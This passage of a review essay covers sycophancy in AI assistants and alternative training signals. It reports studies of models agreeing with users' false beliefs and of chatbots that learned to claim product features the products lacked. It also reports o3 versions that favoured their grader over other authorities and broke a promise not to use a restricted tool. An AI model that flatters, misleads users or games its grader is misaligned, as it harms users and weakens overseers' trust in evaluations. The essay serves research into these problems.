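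If such effects occur outside the laboratory, they would add to the supply of provocative content that Clementson describes, because a model can learn much faster than a human creator which content spreads. An audience of twenty simulated people is a weak basis for predicting what would succeed on a real platform.

### Sycophancy without ratings

A developer can make a model sycophantic without training it on anyone's approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's answers in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content. They then used only supervised fine-tuning to train five models to imitate the rewritten answers.

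The warm models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Their error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the original models' on ordinary questions, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These performed about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors.

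The rewritten answers may still have taught some deference directly, since making a correction warmer can also make it softer. Either way, the cause was the developer's choice of examples. Of the four explanations, this fits supply, except that the supply comes from the developer rather than from users.

### How preferences amplify agreement

The experiment on warmth shows that sycophancy can arise without training on user approval. Shapira and colleagues prove that training on preferences increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of e^(β × r) is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the training pressure. When that pressure is weak, the condition reduces to comparing the two groups' average scores.

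Training can reduce agreement even when most comparisons favor it. Suppose an agreeing answer is compared with ten corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time, but beats the tenth only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the corrections have a slightly higher average score because the formula gives great weight to a lopsided loss, so training would reduce agreement.

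Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

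They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%, whatever the value of β. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of training the least. But it needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and it leaves the original 20% in place. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, though earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

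### What was there before preference training

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three tests. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it sides with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology, and the third how often it flatters or avoids challenging people who ask for advice. The averages across the three families are:

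| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the final level was present before preference training. That stage raised the score in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest rise in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during training on tasks with checkable answers, which did not involve anyone's approval.

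The researchers also looked for the source of this behaviour in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly different datasets activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training activated it to a similar degree, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. This evidence is only suggestive, because an example can activate the pattern without having taught the behaviour.

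A larger problem is that stronger commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote many of the supervised fine-tuning examples. A small model that imitates them could pick up a habit that began with human raters. Yang and colleagues recognize this possibility but can't check it, because the companies don't publish their training data. The order of training stages within one model therefore doesn't show where the habit came from.

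### Raters, AI judges and memory

A third study, from researchers at Meta, counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first examined three collections of human preferences. For each one, they took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable:

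| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid workers) | Chatbot Arena (public website) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which is a fair summary of the first and third collections. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena is also the collection most similar to thumbs-up ratings, because visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that letting people judge answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophancy, since they will tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes. The Chatbot Arena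 figures fit that conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

Many developers replace some human raters with AI judges, which can introduce the same bias. The Meta team asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained one small model many times, with instructions that either emphasized a value or favoured its opposite. For all 20 values, emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement than favouring its opposite, by an average of 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked these values as likely to have this effect. With a random set of 20 values, the differences went in both directions.

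Personalization had a larger effect and required no training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

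This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. But the tests cover only half of the feedback loop, because each consisted of one answer to an invented user. A full test would follow real people over weeks to see whether agreement changes their beliefs, and whether those changes then alter what the assistant stores about them.

Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. If people with extreme views more often sound closed to disagreement, assistants will correct them less than they correct other users.

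### How far the findings conflict

Shapira and colleagues explain how much sycophancy preference training adds to a model, while Yang and colleagues measure how much was there before that training. A rise from 78% to 79% is consistent with both accounts. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts small and inconsistent changes on average, because the reward models favoured agreement on some questions and correction on others. It also implies that training changes little when a model already agrees almost always or almost never. With β at 1 and the preferences from the first example, agreement rises by 7 points from a starting rate of 20%, but only 3 points from 90%.

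Yang and colleagues' data show a hint of the theorized bias. In all three model families, the answers that preference training rewarded activated the agreement pattern more strongly than the rejected answers did. However, the bias added little in these models to what earlier training stages had produced.

The main disagreement is over which training stage is most responsible, and the answer may differ between models. Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on fixed, published datasets. OpenAI added ratings from its own users to a model that had already been through several rounds of training, and the model's behavior changed enough for the public to notice. Evidence that preference training contributed little to OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 doesn't rule out a large effect from live user ratings in ChatGPT.

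Different definitions make the comparison harder. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and find that none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic. They also warn that tests built on a description of the user can fail to distinguish sycophancy from ordinary personalization. If a user favours lower taxes and the assistant agrees, Yang and colleagues' opinion test counts the answer as sycophantic, whereas the Meta team first checks whether the claim called for disagreement.

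A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with its users' ratings and one without, and apply the same measures to both. OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4o, but its public account doesn't include such a comparison.

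## Options for training signals in assistants

A company that stopped training on its users' ratings would need another training signal, and it has at least seven kinds to choose from. All of them change the objective, and some also change whose judgments count or keep users' reactions out of the feedback loop. None of them removes extreme material from the text a model first learned from.

| Signal | What it observes | How soon | Whose judgement counts | Causes it addresses besides the objective | How a model can game it |
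|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention and session length | Whether people keep talking or come back | Minutes for length, weeks for retention | Users, through their behaviour | None | Encouraging dependence |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Approval of one reply | Seconds | The few users who click | None | Flattery |
| Side-by-side comparisons | Which of two replies someone prefers | Seconds | Users or paid raters | Voting, if the developer picks voters at random | Flattery, a confident tone |
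| Hindsight ratings | Satisfaction once the outcome is known | Weeks, or seconds if simulated | Better-informed users | Demand that doesn't survive the outcome | Steering people away from choices they could later regret |
| Expert raters | Quality according to guidelines | Days | Experts and whoever writes the guidelines | Voting and the loop | Errors that experts can't spot |
| Written principles | Whether a reply fits a set of rules | Seconds | The developer | Voting and the loop | Exploiting the wording or the AI judge |
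| Well-being measures | Changes in people's lives | Weeks or months | Users, through questions that researchers choose | The loop, if the measure detects changes in people | Influencing how people answer |

### Behaviour and quick approval

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits seem a better target than long sessions. In Irvine and colleagues' Chai trial, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back.

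But people also return to things they depend on. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the person. Someone who asks for reassurance about the same relationship every night counts as a better outcome than someone who sorts out the problem and leaves. Retention is also hard to train on, because it is measured after many replies and doesn't show which of them mattered.

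Meta tried a quicker signal that predicts retention, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). When the share of replies that someone hearted on their first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

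In one study, researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts users leave on replies, and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Real users left 9.7% more hearts when the new reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more when it had a weight of 0.3. The replies also became bubblier. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

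Users leave a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, often as a warm way to end a conversation, so the assistant learned to write conversation endings. The reward model trained on hearts also gave justified refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues write that helpfulness and safety held up alongside the gains, but both scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight.

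Asking people to choose between two replies to the same message removes part of this problem, because an emotional topic gives neither reply an advantage. People still choose immediately, however. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that people liked GPT-4o largely because its training used such choices, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. But early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

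### Ratings after the outcome

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that they will withhold the last month's rent because the landlord will probably keep the deposit. The assistant could say this is fair, or it could warn of a late fee and suggest asking for a joint inspection instead. People rate the agreeable reply higher at first.

A month later, 60% of those who got the agreeable reply have withheld the rent, paid a fee and lowered their rating to 1.5. The others haven't changed their minds. Of those who got the corrective reply, half have recovered their deposit and raised their rating to 4.5.

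| Average rating out of 5 | Agreeable reply | Corrective reply |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| After a month | 2.7 | 4.0 |

If the developer takes a weighted average of the two ratings, the corrective reply scores higher once the later rating has more than about 43% of the weight. But the result depends on who answers the follow-up. If only one in ten of the people who paid a fee responds, perhaps because the rest have stopped using the assistant, the agreeable reply's average later rating rises to 4.1 and that reply scores higher again.

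*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome of a conversation instead of waiting for it. The paper's chatbots advise shoppers who can't see every feature of a product, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. During training, a language model plays the shopper and chooses what to buy. It judges the conversation only after it is told whether the product meets the shopper's requirement.

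A simulated shopper's real benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the shoppers judged conversations before learning the outcome, their satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked.

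Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings couldn't have told the two chatbots apart. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen, which the assistant can inflate. If a simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's reply, even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, although it could still teach the assistant to give bad advice.

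However, the method has a gap because people who bought nothing received no further information. Their later ratings couldn't show whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant that learned to discourage travel shows that training can lead a system to exploit this kind of gap.

Political beliefs, such as whether a group deserves hostility, are also much harder to check than claims about a television, which a buyer can test after delivery. Someone whose views have hardened over months of an assistant's agreement may value that agreement even more in hindsight. A delayed rating would then reward the assistant for changing the user's views, which is the problem that penalties on induced shifts try to solve.

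### Judges other than the user

Expert raters can penalize a false reply that pleased the user. They also interrupt the feedback loop, because users' reactions no longer train the model. In the GPT-4o episode, expert testers sensed a problem that had not shown up in users' ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when incorporating user feedback.

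Experts can be fooled too. Williams and colleagues cite research in which models trained on raters' approval learned to mislead those raters about factual questions and computer code.

A developer can instead write down principles and have a language model grade each reply against them. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the best-known version, in which the AI's judgements train a reward model. This is fast and cheap, and outsiders can criticize the rules if the developer publishes them. But a badly worded rule can cause the problem it was meant to prevent, as happened when instructions for "social harmony" rewarded assistants for avoiding corrections.

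Good scores on safety tests are also weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. The safety examples improved the results of Williams and colleagues' model on standard safety tests but did little to stop it from giving harmful advice.

### What platforms learned from surveys and labels

Social media companies have more experience with alternatives to engagement. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and on leaked documents. One alternative is a quality label, a score that raters or software give to a post regardless of who reads it.

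The benefits of quality labels can take a long time to appear. When Facebook removed some of its quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but more than recovered within three months. Someone who measured only the first three or four weeks would have wrongly concluded in both cases that ranking for quality reduces engagement. An assistant that corrects its users might also lose some approval at first and gain loyalty later, though evidence from feeds can't establish that.

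Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Platforms can send a survey to a random sample of users, so the most active users don't dominate the answers the way they dominate reactions. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

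Few people fill in surveys, so companies have to predict most answers. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. People also answer differently depending on whether they are asked if they like a post or if it is good for the world. They give most things a 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

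Surveys about people's lives in general are even less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 6,300 people per version to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. A large company could use these surveys to compare two versions of an assistant, but not to score individual replies.

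Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer a mode that aims at long-term well-being. They cite a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but ended up no better off. They suggest scoring replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Another option, which takes more work, is to compare whole conversations by how much people later regret them. They don't report a trial of either method. A model could easily learn to add a perfunctory question about the other person's feelings, so developers would need to check the reply scores against the regret comparisons.

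One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works", because it is easier to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers than to make people happier in general. For an assistant, the equivalent might be asking whether someone regretted acting on a particular reply.

### Asking people which values to serve

A developer could also ask people about their values once instead of about each reply, much as the controls in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* do for feeds. In a blind comparison, people could recognize the feed that followed their settings, but less easily when they adjusted more values at once.

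*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When designing a feed for a fictional person, participants favoured accuracy and diversity, and they found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the gap is. People may also choose more high-mindedly for someone else than for themselves.

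An assistant that follows a user's stated values may only confirm them. If someone ranks security and tradition highest and then asks about immigration, the assistant could choose every example and argument to fit those values, and the user would have requested that. The stated-preference feed on Twitter had a similar weakness: it kept attacks on the reader's opponents. A safer design would let stated values influence the assistant's priorities and tone, but not the facts it gives or whether it mentions a good opposing argument.

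Users could also ask an assistant to disagree with them. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose between a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks along with them and a "coach" that challenges them. Perhaps few people would choose the coach, since on most platforms only a few percent of users ever use the ranking controls.

### When training pushes a good signal too far

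All these signals are proxies for what developers want, and a proxy that works under light optimization can fail under heavy optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized replies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

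For best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N replies, they found this relationship:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected replies are from what the model would normally write, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b is how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of 4 replies gives a gold score of 0.64, the best of 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

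More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K, which equals d², limits how far training may move the model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with log M, because a larger K risks over-optimization.

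In both experiments, the labels came from the standard the researchers wanted to satisfy. Users' ratings may reflect a different standard. If people systematically prefer agreement, collecting more ratings will only measure that preference more precisely. Removing the bias requires a different signal or an explicit penalty, like the correction Shapira and colleagues derived.

### Training that teaches a model about its grader

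Even with an accurate training signal, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards instead of learning to do what its developers want. The two habits are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call the first habit reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

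Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of computer code, while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy tends to write in the style its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the other one.

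The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise:

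| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when the grader appeared to reward honesty. An evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty would therefore have ranked the late version as more trustworthy.

These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The tests also mostly involved coding, where automatic checks are common. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but, in ordinary chat, follow simpler habits of pleasing users. Still, hindsight ratings, expert scores and written principles would all act as graders. Improving them should improve replies that a model expects someone to grade,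 but may not improve its other replies.

### The case for keeping users' feedback

Users know things that expert raters can't see, such as whether the code ran or whether a letter sounded like them. OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Facebook's experience supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report that negative reactions there were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But when Facebook used predicted dislikes in its ranking, viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and people rated posts as more worth their time.

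Some complaints are about justified refusals or unwelcome corrections, so a developer has to find out why people complained before training on their complaints. However, a developer who ignores complaints could easily build an assistant that is accurate and principled but unhelpful.

Replacing users' feedback also gives developers more power. Han and colleagues argue that experts who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Whoever writes the guidelines, the principles or the well-being questions decides what counts as a fair account of a political dispute, possibly for hundreds of millions of people. Even with surveys, Cunningham and colleagues point out, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion of content.

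To address the objection about paternalism, Anderson and colleagues want the well-being mode to be optional, to give reasons when it disagrees, and to let users overrule it. They acknowledge that defaults and labels could still steer people.

A developer can keep users' feedback without maximizing it, for instance by using complaints to find faults and giving approval only a small weight. The developer also needs at least one measure it doesn't train on, such as hindsight ratings from a random sample of users. Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they tracked a score they weren't optimizing.
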